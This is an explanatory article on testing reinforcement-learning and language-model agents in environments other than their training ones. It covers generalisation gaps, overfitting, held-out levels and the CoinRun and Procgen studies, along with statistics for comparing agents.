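# Testing AI agents in environments that differ from the ones they trained in

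## Why a score from the training environment can mislead

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a program that observes and acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated road, a website or a physical room. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers long scored such agents in the same environment the agents had trained in. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this habit with supervised learning, where programs learn from labelled examples and researchers routinely keep test data separate from training data. Many competitions and benchmarks now apply the same separation to agents by changing the environment before the test.

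### Basic concepts

A robot has to cross a room with obstacles to reach a door on the far side. The robot's control program is the agent. The environment is the room, the obstacles and the physics that determine what happens when a wheel turns. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action, such as turning left. The agent's policy is the rule, usually learned, that turns observations into actions. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position until the robot reaches the door or runs out of time.

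Engineers usually train such a robot in a simulator first, where a generator places the obstacles. Each arrangement of obstacles is called a level. The generator builds each level from a number called the seed. Seed 7 always yields the same level, and seed 8 yields another. An organiser who trains the robot on seeds 1 to 200 and tests it on other seeds can be sure that it has never crossed the test rooms before. The test rooms are called held-out levels, and the test is zero-shot if the robot gets no further training in them. The generalisation gap is the score on the training levels minus the score on the test levels. Kirk and colleagues point out that a small gap does not prove skill, because a policy that acts at random does equally badly on both sets.

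### Memorised levels and over-tuned methods

Suppose the robot reaches the door in every training episode. It may have learned to steer around obstacles, or its policy may have memorised the levels by storing a fixed sequence of turns for each room, such as three left turns for the room with a red chair by the window.

A score can also mislead because of the designer's choices, such as how the robot represents its position, how fast it learns and how heavily collisions are penalized. A designer who tries many variants and keeps the one that scores best has fitted the learning method to one simulator, even if every policy it produces is really learned. In the 2011 paper *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues distinguished two kinds of overfitting. They used "data overfitting" for a learned policy that fails on fresh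 data from the same environment, and "environment overfitting" for a learning method that fails in other environments it was meant for.

Whiteson and colleagues give the example of Mountain Car, a classic exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gather enough momentum to climb out. Because the optimal policy is known, a designer can submit a "learning algorithm" that applies it from the first step and learns nothing. It will outperform every algorithm that does learn, since those make mistakes in their early episodes, but its score measures how much the designer knew about Mountain Car. Whiteson and colleagues think researchers who tailor algorithms to a familiar environment mostly do so unintentionally. They accept that results on a single environment can be meaningful when designers make an honest effort to set their knowledge aside, but nobody can tell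 from the score whether they did.

A simulator can produce unlimited fresh episodes, which helps against memorisation but makes over-tuning by the designer worse. In supervised learning, scarce data leaves the designer unsure which source the examples came from, so the safest choice is a method that works for a range of possible sources. With a simulator, the designer can try any number of state representations, starting values and learning rates, and learns more about the test conditions from each trial, until there may be little uncertainty left. A million more episodes in the same room would make the robot's score more precise but would give no information about a different room.

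Much the same problem affects agents built on large language models. Their designers often leave the model unchanged and work on the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions. To show how little a score on the 25 public games means, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the full public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another game. Neither game is among the three the paper names as the researchers' starting games, so these results are better read as evidence that hand-built strategies carry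 over unevenly than as a clean comparison of seen and unseen games.

Later scores on the same benchmark need similar care. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a harness that was developed on the 25 public games and scored 100 on all of them, while the best published result on the semi-private games under the standard harness was 81.17%. Over-tuning cannot explain the whole gap, because the models and scoring conditions also differed and the public games are easier by design. *Continual-ARC* (2026) adjusts for the difference in difficulty by selecting private games on which a reference model, Kimi, solves the same share of levels as on the public ones, 28%. A learner that then does clearly worse on the private games has probably been tuned to the public ones. The match is approximate, since the shares were 27% and 33% when the researchers ran Kimi through its developer's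 own service, a difference of about one standard error.

Designers have also begun to use software that repeatedly revises a harness in response to test results. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that earlier work took this feedback from the same benchmark it used for the final score. They tested automatic revision on 89 command-line tasks with three models, and it raised the average first-attempt score from 67.6% to 69.7%. Making five independent attempts with the original harness and keeping one that passed the task's tests gave 82.0%. These results suggest that much of the apparent improvement in harnesses comes from repeated tries at the same tasks. The revised harnesses also showed limited benefit on held-out tasks.

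### The maze experiments of 2018

Whiteson and colleagues had seen little danger of data overfitting in reinforcement learning, because an evaluator with a simulator can always draw fresh data. That assessment changed when researchers began training large neural networks on fixed pools of levels. The standard historical demonstration is *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018).

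Their agent moved through a grid maze that held five objects. Two were worth 1 point each, two took away 1 point each, and the fifth, a key worth 0.1, ended the episode. The agent lost 1 point if it failed to take the key within 200 steps, and 0.01 each time it tried to walk into a wall, so a perfect episode scored 2.1. The mazes came in three versions: an empty room of 9 × 9 squares, a 13 × 13 room with eight obstacles, and a 13 × 13 network of tunnels. The level number was the seed, and the researchers kept separate pools of numbers for training and testing. Several copies of the agent learned on the training levels while another played the test levels, using the latest version of the network but not contributing to the learning.

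The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels. They also ran a harsher version in which each object's reward changed sign with probability one half. The seed fixed these changes, so an object had the same reward each time a level reappeared, but agents could no longer infer that reward from the object's appearance. They could do well only by remembering each level. The test levels kept their ordinary rewards. The table gives results for the empty room, averaged over the three agents with the best training scores.

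| Training levels | Training score | Test score | Training score, random rewards | Test score, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With ordinary rewards, all four training scores are perfect, so they can't be used to tell the agents apart. The agents that had seen 10 levels scored below zero on new ones, as one would expect of an untrained agent. The columns for random rewards show that the networks could store 1,000 arbitrary levels almost without error.

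Researchers who worked on Atari games had usually relied on added randomness instead of separate test levels, and with good reason. A program called Brute, which searches for a fixed sequence of actions and replays it regardless of what is on the screen, had at one time beaten the best learning method on 45 of 55 games. A little randomness breaks such a sequence. Zhang and colleagues tried two common ways of adding it. With random starts, the agent begins at a different point in the same maze. With sticky actions, the environment repeats the previous action with a probability of 0.25 instead of carrying out the agent's new choice.

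Sticky actions and random starts slightly raised test scores in the empty room, but the agents still fitted the random rewards almost perfectly. Both methods were worse at detecting overfitting than at preventing it, because agents that failed on the test levels kept their high scores on the training levels after the researchers added sticky actions, random starts or both.

Recordings of individual episodes suggest why. When a sticky action pushed one overfitted agent off its route, the agent stepped back and carried on. In an unfamiliar maze, the same agent took a nearby object and then stayed in its corner until time ran out. Zhang and colleagues describe what it had learned as a "soft" lookup table, one that tolerates small disturbances. A random start far from the usual route could expose this kind of agent, but not agents that had memorised the rewards of many levels and also learned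 how mazes work in general. The researchers picked these recordings by hand as illustrations, so the scores are the main evidence. They advised keeping training and test levels apart even when the environment is noisy.

Training on enough levels can prevent memorisation, but the number needed depends on the task. In the empty room, 100 levels were enough for the different ways of scoring to give similar results, while the tunnels needed more than 1,000. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) found that about 10 training seeds were enough for Acrobot, a simple task of swinging a two-part pendulum, but 100 were too few for a ball-throwing robot with five possible target boxes instead of one.

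Recent work has found the same pattern with newer algorithms. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that after 30 million steps, an agent performed steadily on its single training level but still performed poorly on unseen ones. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on 200 levels of a game called heist. Longer training raised the training score to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but did not change the score on held-out levels, which was no higher than random play could explain.

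### Robustness and generalisation to a new task

A drop in score after a change can mean different things, depending on the agent's intended task. Robustness is how well the agent performs that task when conditions change. A robot trained to reach a door is robust if it still gets there after someone has moved the chairs or polished the floor. Fetching a key is a new task, so failing at it isn't evidence of poor robustness.

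Whiteson and colleagues distinguish fitting from overfitting. Fitting means adapting a method to its intended environments, even if it then performs worse in all others, and they consider this always desirable. Overfitting means adapting the method to the evaluation in a way that makes it perform worse in the intended environments. For a robot fitted to flat floors, being unable to climb stairs is a fault only if the robot was meant to handle stairs. Organisers therefore need to define the intended range of environments before they can treat a low score as a fault.

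In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents by reinforcement learning in five environments and found that the agents improved much more in the environment they trained in than in others. A model trained only on easy shopping tasks gained 60.1 points on hard shopping tasks. A smaller model trained on household tasks gained 78.62 points on those tasks but an average of only 4.91 in other environments, and a model trained in a grid world lost an average of 3.23 points in other environments. The other environments required different background knowledge and had different observations and actions, so the results across environments measure performance on new tasks more than robustness.

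A test can also be too similar to training. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compared language models trained by reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training questions with models trained directly on its test questions. The two groups performed almost identically, probably because the two sets of questions share so much structure that it hardly matters which one a model has seen. Levels generated from new seeds carry the same risk if the generator itself doesn't vary, which is a reason to make deliberate changes to the environment as well.

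### What a test can change

An organiser who wants to change the robot's environment has five things to work with:

- Layout: the obstacles, walls, objects or goal are in new places.
- Starting state: the room is the same, but the robot begins in another corner or faces the wall.
- Physics and sensing: the floor is slippery, a motor is weaker, or the camera image is dark or noisy.
- Co-players: other agents share the room, as opponents or partners, and behave in unfamiliar ways. A second robot may refuse to give way.
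- Rules: success requires something else, or actions have new effects. The door may open only after the robot has touched a marker.

The boundaries between these kinds of change are partly a matter of convention. Kirk and colleagues sort changes by the formal parts of a decision problem: the initial state, the dynamics, the observations and the reward. In their scheme, layout and starting position both belong to the initial state, and a new rule may alter the dynamics, the reward or both. Their survey leaves out co-players. They note that a co-player could be modelled as part of the dynamics, but that the methods for dealing with other agents tend to be quite different.

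*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) reports that new layouts or characters can make language-model agents improve more slowly with experience, even though the underlying rules are the same.

Benchmarks test some of these changes more often than others. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 varied the initial state and 29 varied the observations, while 20 varied the reward and 19 varied the dynamics. Kirk and colleagues attribute this largely to engineering effort, since rearranging objects or changing their appearance is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. An agent that does well on many such benchmarks may therefore have had little exposure to altered physics or goals.

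## Drawing test environments from a distribution and scoring the results

An organiser who varies the test environment has to decide which versions to include and how often each should come up. Whiteson and colleagues specify both with a generalised environment, a pair G = (Θ, µ), where Θ is a set of environments and µ gives the probability of drawing each one. For every test trial, the evaluator draws an environment θ from Θ according to µ, and the agent's score summarises its results over all the trials. For the robot that has to cross a room, Θ could be every room the generator can build, and µ could make cluttered rooms twice as likely as empty ones.

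The idea came out of the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition, which the same researchers helped to organise. In *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition*, Whiteson, Tanner and White (2010) describe its evaluation as a fundamental redesign meant to encourage robust learning methods. In one event, a simulated helicopter had to hover as close as possible to a fixed point in an unknown wind. Wind speeds along two axes defined each environment, and each speed was drawn uniformly between −5 and 5 metres per second. Entrants received ten sample environments in advance. The organisers then ran each agent in 15 newly drawn winds, for 1,000 episodes per wind. The winning team had prepared one policy for each sample wind. In each run, its agent first flew one episode with each of the ten policies, then used the best one for the remaining 990.

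When test environments are drawn from a distribution, a designer can spend months tuning an agent without finding out which wind it will face. Submitting a ready-made optimal policy, as a designer could for Mountain Car, no longer works because no fixed policy does well across many settings of such an environment, except in degenerate cases, as Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009) point out in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*.

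Kirk and colleagues use a similar formulation for policies that have finished training. Their contextual Markov decision process adds a context c to the usual description of a decision problem (states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states). The context can be a seed or a list of parameters, such as colours and camera angles. It stays fixed throughout an episode and determines everything about the level except the available actions. The distribution over contexts, p(c), corresponds to µ, and the organiser chooses one set of contexts for training and another for testing. In Procgen, a suite of video games with generated levels, agents usually train on 200 seeds and are tested on all seeds.

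The two formulations measure different abilities. The helicopter agents kept learning in each test environment, and the rewards they collected while learning counted towards the score. Kirk and colleagues allow no further training, although the policy may react to what it observed earlier in the episode. An agent that learns quickly from its first mistakes could do well in the helicopter event but badly in a zero-shot test.

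### Open, secret and meta-generalised methods

In what Whiteson and colleagues call the open generalised method, the organiser publishes the distribution G. Designers can draw as many environments from it as they like and experiment in them without limit. The evaluator then draws new ones for the test. The method protects against data overfitting because the test generates fresh data, and against environment overfitting because nobody knows in advance which environments will be drawn.

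Designers can still tailor an agent to G as a whole, but this isn't overfitting if G exactly describes the conditions the agent is meant for.

But the organiser often knows the intended conditions only roughly. Someone preparing a helicopter for a real site may have a few weeks of wind records and be unsure about the rest of the year. An agent can then do well in G but badly at the site, which Whiteson and colleagues call uncertainty overfitting. The open method does not protect against this, because it treats an uncertain description of the target as if it were exact.

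Their secret generalised method hides G from designers, who receive a fixed set of tuning environments. The evaluator then tests the agents on a different sample from the same source. A designer with ten sample winds needs an agent that works under every distribution that could plausibly have produced those ten. An organiser with measurements of 40 real rooms can release 10 and test on the other 30 without writing down Θ and µ.

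Secrecy requires a neutral party to run the test and keep the environments hidden. This is practical in a one-off contest, because all agents take the test at about the same time and the organisers can publish everything afterwards, as they did with the 2008 helicopter software. Comparing agents over several years is much harder, because the environments would have to stay hidden the whole time, even from teams that submit repeatedly. Whiteson and colleagues therefore recommend the secret method for competitions and the open one for tracking progress over time.

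In their 2009 paper, Whiteson and colleagues wrote that agents should perform robustly for a given distribution, and they did not ask for it to be kept secret. They doubted that anyone could test robustness to an unknown distribution, because researchers learn more about a benchmark's distribution the longer they work with it. When agents came close to the maximum score, organisers could enlarge Θ. Their doubt about testing on unknown distributions still applies to any secret benchmark that stays in use for years.

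The meta-generalised method aims for the same protection without secrecy. It uses a pair H = (Γ, τ), where Γ is a set of generalised environments and τ gives the probability of each. For the helicopter, the evaluator might first draw a site, such as a windy coast or a sheltered valley, and then draw a series of winds typical of that site. The winds in a series are related, so the agent can learn from the early ones what kind of site it is at, and a single long list of winds would not capture this. Designers may know H in full but still won't know which site will be drawn. Whiteson and colleagues note two drawbacks. The organiser has to specify H, and has to run many trials because each site drawn needs its own series.

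### The tile-coding experiment

Whiteson and colleagues compared three versions of tile coding to show what a generalised test can reveal. Tile coding divides the range of each observed quantity, such as a car's position, into cells and stores learned values for them. A simple implementation needs to know the range in advance. If the assumed range is far too wide, most cells go unused and the agent can only coarsely distinguish the values it encounters.

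The adaptive version started without the range of values and spread a fixed number of cells over the values it had encountered so far. Whenever a value fell outside that range, it transferred what it had learned to a wider one. The baseline version used a fixed range wide enough for every environment in the experiment. A third version, called the cheater, was given the exact range for each environment.

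They built generalised versions of three standard exercises: Mountain Car, the pendulum task Acrobot, and Puddle World. They drew each environment's level of random disturbance uniformly between 0 and 0.5. Each environment also distorted the observations in its own way, by scaling, shifting, inverting or bending them, so their ranges differed widely between environments. Starting states were equally likely to be fixed or random.

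For each version, the researchers tried all 3,024 combinations of seven learning rates, nine values of the parameter λ and 48 ways of arranging the tiles. They ran each configuration once, for 70,000 steps, in each of 25 tuning environments. They then ran the configuration with the highest average reward per episode once in each of 100 new test environments. The best of 3,024 configurations will owe some of its tuning score to luck, so they needed new environments to get an unbiased score.

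The adaptive version beat the baseline in all three exercises, by statistically significant margins at the 5% level, and roughly matched the cheater. In a single environment, a designer would have found the right range by trial and error, so adapting would have brought no advantage. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the variation to favour the adaptive version. The experiment is good evidence that a generalised test can detect a useful kind of adaptation, but it provides little information about how valuable range-adaptive tile coding would be in practice.

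### Expected score, generalisation gap and worst cases

Let S(π, c) be the average score of a policy π on level c. The expected test score is the mean of S over the test distribution:

J_test(π) = E[S(π, c)], with c drawn from the test distribution.

An organiser estimates it by running the agent on n sampled levels and averaging the results, (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n. The same calculation on the training levels gives J_train, and the generalisation gap is the difference:

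Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_test(π).

Suppose a contest publishes ten room layouts and keeps a larger set of new ones for the test. The public percentages come from repeated episodes in the ten published rooms. The last row of the table is for a reference agent that the organisers trained on the test layouts.

| | Public layouts | Fresh layouts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 40% | 55 points |
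| Agent B | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Reference agent | 95% | 92% | 3 points |

Agent A leads agent B by 15 points on the public layouts, but B leads by 35 on the fresh ones. A buyer whose robot has to work in unfamiliar rooms should choose B, but would have chosen A from the public scores alone. If the robot will only ever work in the ten public rooms, A is the better choice.

Rankings also change in practice. *Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides (Wu, 2024), compares six methods of controlling traffic lights on a common benchmark and on intersections in Salt Lake City. Researchers had found 164 different configurations among 345 intersections there. Fixed timetables ranked fifth on the benchmark but first in Salt Lake City, ahead of every method based on deep reinforcement learning.

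Kirk and colleagues recommend judging agents mainly by test performance in well-defined settings, with the gap between training and test scores as a supplement. The gap can help in choosing between two agents with similar test scores. It also matters to users who need assurance that an agent will perform about as well after deployment as it did in training. They may reasonably prefer an agent with a slightly lower test score and a much smaller gap. The test score has to come first because poor scores in both training and testing can also produce a small gap, as *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found in some games.

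An average can also hide rare but serious failures. Agent B's 75% could mean that it succeeds three times out of four in every room, or that it always succeeds in three-quarters of the rooms and never in the rest. The worst-case score, the minimum of S(π, c) over all levels, distinguishes these cases, but it depends entirely on one level, so a single impossible room reduces it to zero for every agent.

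Averaging over the worst part of the distribution is less fragile. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level α is:

CVaR_α(π) = the mean of S(π, c) over the α% of levels on which π does worst.

With α = 10 this is the lowest-tenth score, and with α = 100 it is the ordinary expected score. Agent B's lowest-tenth score would be 75% in the first case above and 0% in the second.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, estimated this measure from 10,000 random solvable levels. They ran each agent for ten episodes per level, then ran it again on the levels where it had done worst and scored only the second set of runs. Scoring the first set would make the result too low, because some levels end up in the worst group through bad luck. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of success in every episode, whatever the level, would appear to solve only about 23% of episodes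 in its worst tenth of levels, but would solve about 50% when run on those levels again.

In a simulated robot-navigation task, the training methods that Rutherford and colleagues compared had similar average success rates, but their own method did better on the worst levels over a wide range of α. Each agent is scored on its own worst levels, which may not be the same as another agent's, so an organiser who wants to know where two agents differ still needs results for each level.

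### Separating difficulty from overfitting

Agent A lost 55 points on the fresh layouts, but some of that loss may be due to harder rooms rather than overfitting. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats the gap between training and test scores as a direct measure of overfitting, provided the training and test levels come from the same distribution. Even then, ten public rooms can be easier than average by chance. Some organisers also make the public levels easier on purpose, as with ARC-AGI-3. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists environment difficulty among several influences on the gap, along with starting states, model design and optimisation.

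The reference agent's scores allow a rough correction. It trained on the fresh layouts, so unfamiliarity can't explain why it scores 3 points lower there than on the public ones. If those 3 points reflect difficulty, we can estimate that overfitting accounts for about 52 points of agent A's 55-point gap and about 2 points of agent B's 5-point gap.

The correction assumes that the reference agent has not memorised any of the fresh layouts. It may have memorised some, which would raise its 92% and make the difference in difficulty look too small. Training the reference agent on a separate, large pool of both sorts of room would avoid this. The correction also assumes that harder rooms lower every agent's score by the same number of points, but a narrow doorway that a strong agent occasionally misses may stop a weaker one every time.

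Another approach is to compare agents only on the test levels. The regret of a policy, as Rutherford and colleagues define it, is the best achievable score on a level minus the policy's own score there. An impossible room adds no regret, because no agent could have done better. The best achievable score is rarely known outside simple tasks, so a reference agent has to stand in for it. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* does this for language models with a measure called the Oracle Performance Gap:

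OPG = (reference model's test score − ordinary model's test score) / reference model's test score.

Here the reference model is trained directly on the test questions. The same formula gives agent A a gap of (92 − 40) / 92, or 57%, and agent B a gap of 18%. In the paper's experiments on mathematics questions, a model trained to imitate worked solutions from the training set scored 42.0%, and a model trained on the test questions scored 64.2%. The gap is therefore 35%. The near-identical scores of the models trained by reinforcement learning, mentioned earlier, give a gap close to zero.

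An average over easy and hard levels can also hide differences. The same paper describes five models, each trained on mathematics problems of one difficulty. Their average scores across all difficulties were nearly identical, but models trained on easy problems did badly on hard ones, while models trained on hard problems had much less trouble with easy ones. Organisers can reveal these differences by reporting a separate score for each difficulty level.

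### Combining scores from unlike environments

Success rates from different rooms are easy to average, but rewards from different games or physical tasks often aren't, because designers choose the scale of a reward more or less arbitrarily. Mountain Car usually deducts 1 point per time step, but deducting 1,000 or 0.001 would leave the problem unchanged. Whiteson and colleagues use temperatures to illustrate the difficulty. The average of −32 and 130 is higher than the average of −10 and 100. But if the first number in each pair is in Celsius and the second in Fahrenheit, converting everything to Celsius reverses the order, with averages of about 11 and 14.

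Dividing each score by a reference agent's score puts environments on a common scale, but the ranking may then depend on which agent is the reference. Whiteson and colleagues instead propose running two agents on the same series of environments and counting how often each outscores the other. The sign test compares these counts with what chance would produce if each agent were equally likely to win in each environment. A split at least as lopsided as 15 to 5 would then occur only about 4% of the time. For more than two agents, Copeland's method treats each trial as a voter and selects the agent with the best record in pairwise contests.

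They tried this on a combined set of the three exercises from the tile-coding experiment. The adaptive configuration with the highest average score did significantly worse in head-to-head comparisons than the one Copeland's method selected. Copeland's method itself selects using head-to-head results, so this shows that average scores and Copeland's method can disagree, but not which is better.

Counting wins ignores how large they are. At the 2009 competition, one helicopter entry performed best in 19 of 20 test runs, crashed in the other and finished second. A sign test would have strongly favoured it. To describe typical performance, Wu recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of results before averaging. This would also have removed the crash, which for a real helicopter matters more than the 19 good flights. Whiteson and colleagues advise using averages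 when the environments are similar and µ reflects real uncertainty, such as the wind, and counting wins when the environments differ greatly in kind.

### Sampling error

A test uses a sample of layouts, and another sample would give a different score. If an agent runs once on each of n independently drawn layouts and solves a share p of them, the standard error of its success rate is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

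*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies this formula to HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

Suppose agent B solves 75 of 100 fresh layouts and a new agent C solves 70 of another 100. Their standard errors are 4.3 and 4.6 points. The standard error of the difference is √(4.3² + 4.6²), or about 6.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for B's 5-point lead therefore runs from about −7 to 17 points, so this test does not establish which agent is better. B's 35-point lead over agent A is more than five standard errors and is almost certainly real.

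Each agent would need to be tested on about 610 layouts for a 5-point lead to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level. Even with that many, a true 5-point difference would fail to reach significance about half the time.

Running both agents on the same layouts is cheaper. Some rooms are hard for everyone, and with separate samples one agent may happen to get more of them. On shared layouts the evaluator subtracts one agent's result from the other's in each room, and the difficulty the agents have in common cancels out:

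Var(B − C) = Var(B) + Var(C) − 2 Cov(B, C).

The covariance is positive when the agents tend to succeed and fail on the same layouts. Suppose that, of 100 shared layouts, B alone solves 8, C alone solves 3, and the two agents get the same result on the other 89. B still leads by 5 points, but the standard error falls from 6.3 to 3.3 points. This lead is still too small to separate the agents at 100 layouts, but about 165 shared layouts would be enough, instead of 610 for each agent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that evaluators publish these paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations between models' scores. In reinforcement learning, Wu shows that pairing the runs makes an unclear comparison on Mountain Car clearer.

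Repeating runs on the same layouts reduces the standard error less than adding new layouts. Ten runs on each of ten layouts give 100 results, but if the agent either always or never solves a given layout, the 90 repeats add no information. At a 75% success rate, the standard error is then 13.7 percentage points, instead of the 4.3 expected from 100 independent results. Clustered standard errors account for this by treating repeats of one layout as a group. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing language models, they can be more than three times as large as standard errors that ignore the grouping. Repeats are still useful when an agent's results vary within a layout, and they are needed to calculate the lowest-tenth score.

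These calculations don't account for variation in training. The same learning method can produce a good agent from one random seed and a poor one from another, so a claim about the method should be based on several independently trained agents. Wu notes that published studies typically use five runs or fewer and recommends at least 10 to 20.

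## Changing layouts and obstacles

Rearranging the environment is the most common way to change it before a test. This is easy in a simulator because procedural generation can supply unlimited new levels. A test on new levels can reveal that an agent has memorised its training levels, but not that it relies on a feature all the levels share.

### From seed to level

CoinRun, a platform game that OpenAI released in 2018, has a fairly simple level generator. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the generator first picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Based partly on that difficulty, it then chooses the number of sections in the level, the length and height of each section, and how often obstacles appear. The seed determines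 all of these choices.

A world with keys and locked doors needs more planning, since a key could otherwise end up behind the door it opens. Obstacle Tower is a three-dimensional game from the software company Unity, in which an agent climbs a tower floor by floor. Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *Obstacle Tower*, describe a generator that plans the tasks on each floor before it places any rooms:

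1. It starts with a graph that contains only a start and an exit, and applies a series of rewriting rules to it. The finished graph might require the agent to find a key, solve a puzzle and then unlock a door. Some rules repeat a random number of times. Each point in the graph records how many locked doors the agent must open to get there.
2. A second set of rules turns the graph into a grid of rooms.
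3. For each room, the generator picks a template, which is a grid of between 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 squares. A square specifies either a particular object or a category from which the generator draws one at random.

The generator also chooses the lighting and one of five visual themes, which determine the textures and shapes of objects.

Some generators occasionally produce levels that no agent could finish. The designers of Procgen, OpenAI's suite of 16 generated games, believe that more than 99% of its levels are solvable but do not guarantee it (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*). The few unsolvable levels hardly affect an average score.

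To separate training from testing, the organiser fixes a list of training seeds and draws the test levels from the full range of seeds. CoinRun has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible seeds, so even with 16,000 training levels, a randomly drawn test level has less than one chance in 250,000 of being among them.

Procgen studies usually train agents on the first 200 levels of each game, as *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does. Using the same levels makes results easier to compare, but anything unusual about those levels can affect all the studies. The CoinRun researchers drew new training levels each time they repeated their main experiment, so their results depended less on any one set.

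The order of the levels matters too. The Procgen researchers trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, much as in a classic Atari game. Each episode began at the first level, and the agent moved on only if it finished the current one. Most agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth, so a game with hundreds of levels may give an agent practice on only a handful. When the researchers shuffled the levels for the test, performance collapsed, and they concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

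### The CoinRun study

OpenAI's researchers used CoinRun to measure how an agent's score on new levels depends on the number of levels it trained on. They trained eight agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and a ninth on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. The researchers ran the experiment five times with each of two neural networks, a small one then standard for Atari games and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents solved, measured over 10,000 episodes.

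| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved almost every training level but only two-thirds of the new ones. The agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels saw about 2 million different ones. In the same number of episodes, an agent with 100 levels would have played each of them about 20,000 times.

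The small network's generalisation gap shrank from 33 points with 100 training levels to less than 2 with 16,000. The test score rose by 21 points, and a fall in the training score accounted for the rest, about a third of the reduction.

The deeper network had no advantage with 100 training levels, but with 1,000 its success rate on new levels was 12 percentage points higher than the small network's. With 4,000, it did almost as well on new levels as on the ones it had trained on. An organiser therefore can't work out from the game alone how many training levels entrants will need.

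The number of training levels needed to close the gap also varied between games. The researchers built a maze game in which the agent sees only the 9 × 9 squares around it and has to remember where it has been. With 32,000 training mazes, agents solved 99% of those mazes but 93% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000. In a version of CoinRun with coins scattered across platforms, the gap was small by 6,400 levels, but training on more levels continued to raise scores on both training and new levels. The researchers suggest that agents learn skills on the easier levels in a large set and can then use them on harder ones. They later found that some Procgen games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

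They also tried to improve the agents without giving them more levels. With 500 training levels, occasionally replacing the agent's action with a random one raised the test score more than standard remedies did, including dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Randomness helped less in Zhang and colleagues' mazes, where sticky actions and random starts often failed to prevent overfitting.

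### The 2020 Procgen competition

A competition at the NeurIPS 2020 machine-learning conference used both new levels and new games. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, report that 545 people registered and that the organisers evaluated 4,805 submissions. Entrants submitted training code, which the organisers ran. For each game, the code had to produce an agent within 8 million steps and two hours on a single graphics processor.

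In the generalisation track, the code could train on only 200 levels of each game. The organisers then tested the resulting agent on 1,000 randomly drawn levels. The sample-efficiency track, which measured how much an agent could learn from few steps, had the same limit on steps but no limit on levels.

The final used the 16 public Procgen games and four private ones that the organisers made for the competition. Testing on new levels could expose agents that had memorised their 200 training levels. Designers could also have tuned their code to the public games, a form of environment overfitting that the private games could reveal. The agents still trained on each private game before the test, so the competition did not measure whether a policy trained on one game could play another.

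Because the games use different reward scales, the organisers rescaled each result before averaging:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

Here R is the agent's average reward, and R_min and R_max are constants chosen for each game so that nearly all scores fall between 0 and 1. The table shows five of the 11 final results. The baseline is the organisers' own entry, which used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

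| Entry | Trained on 200 levels | Trained on unlimited levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| MSRL | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Joao Schapke | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| three_thirds | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Baseline | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

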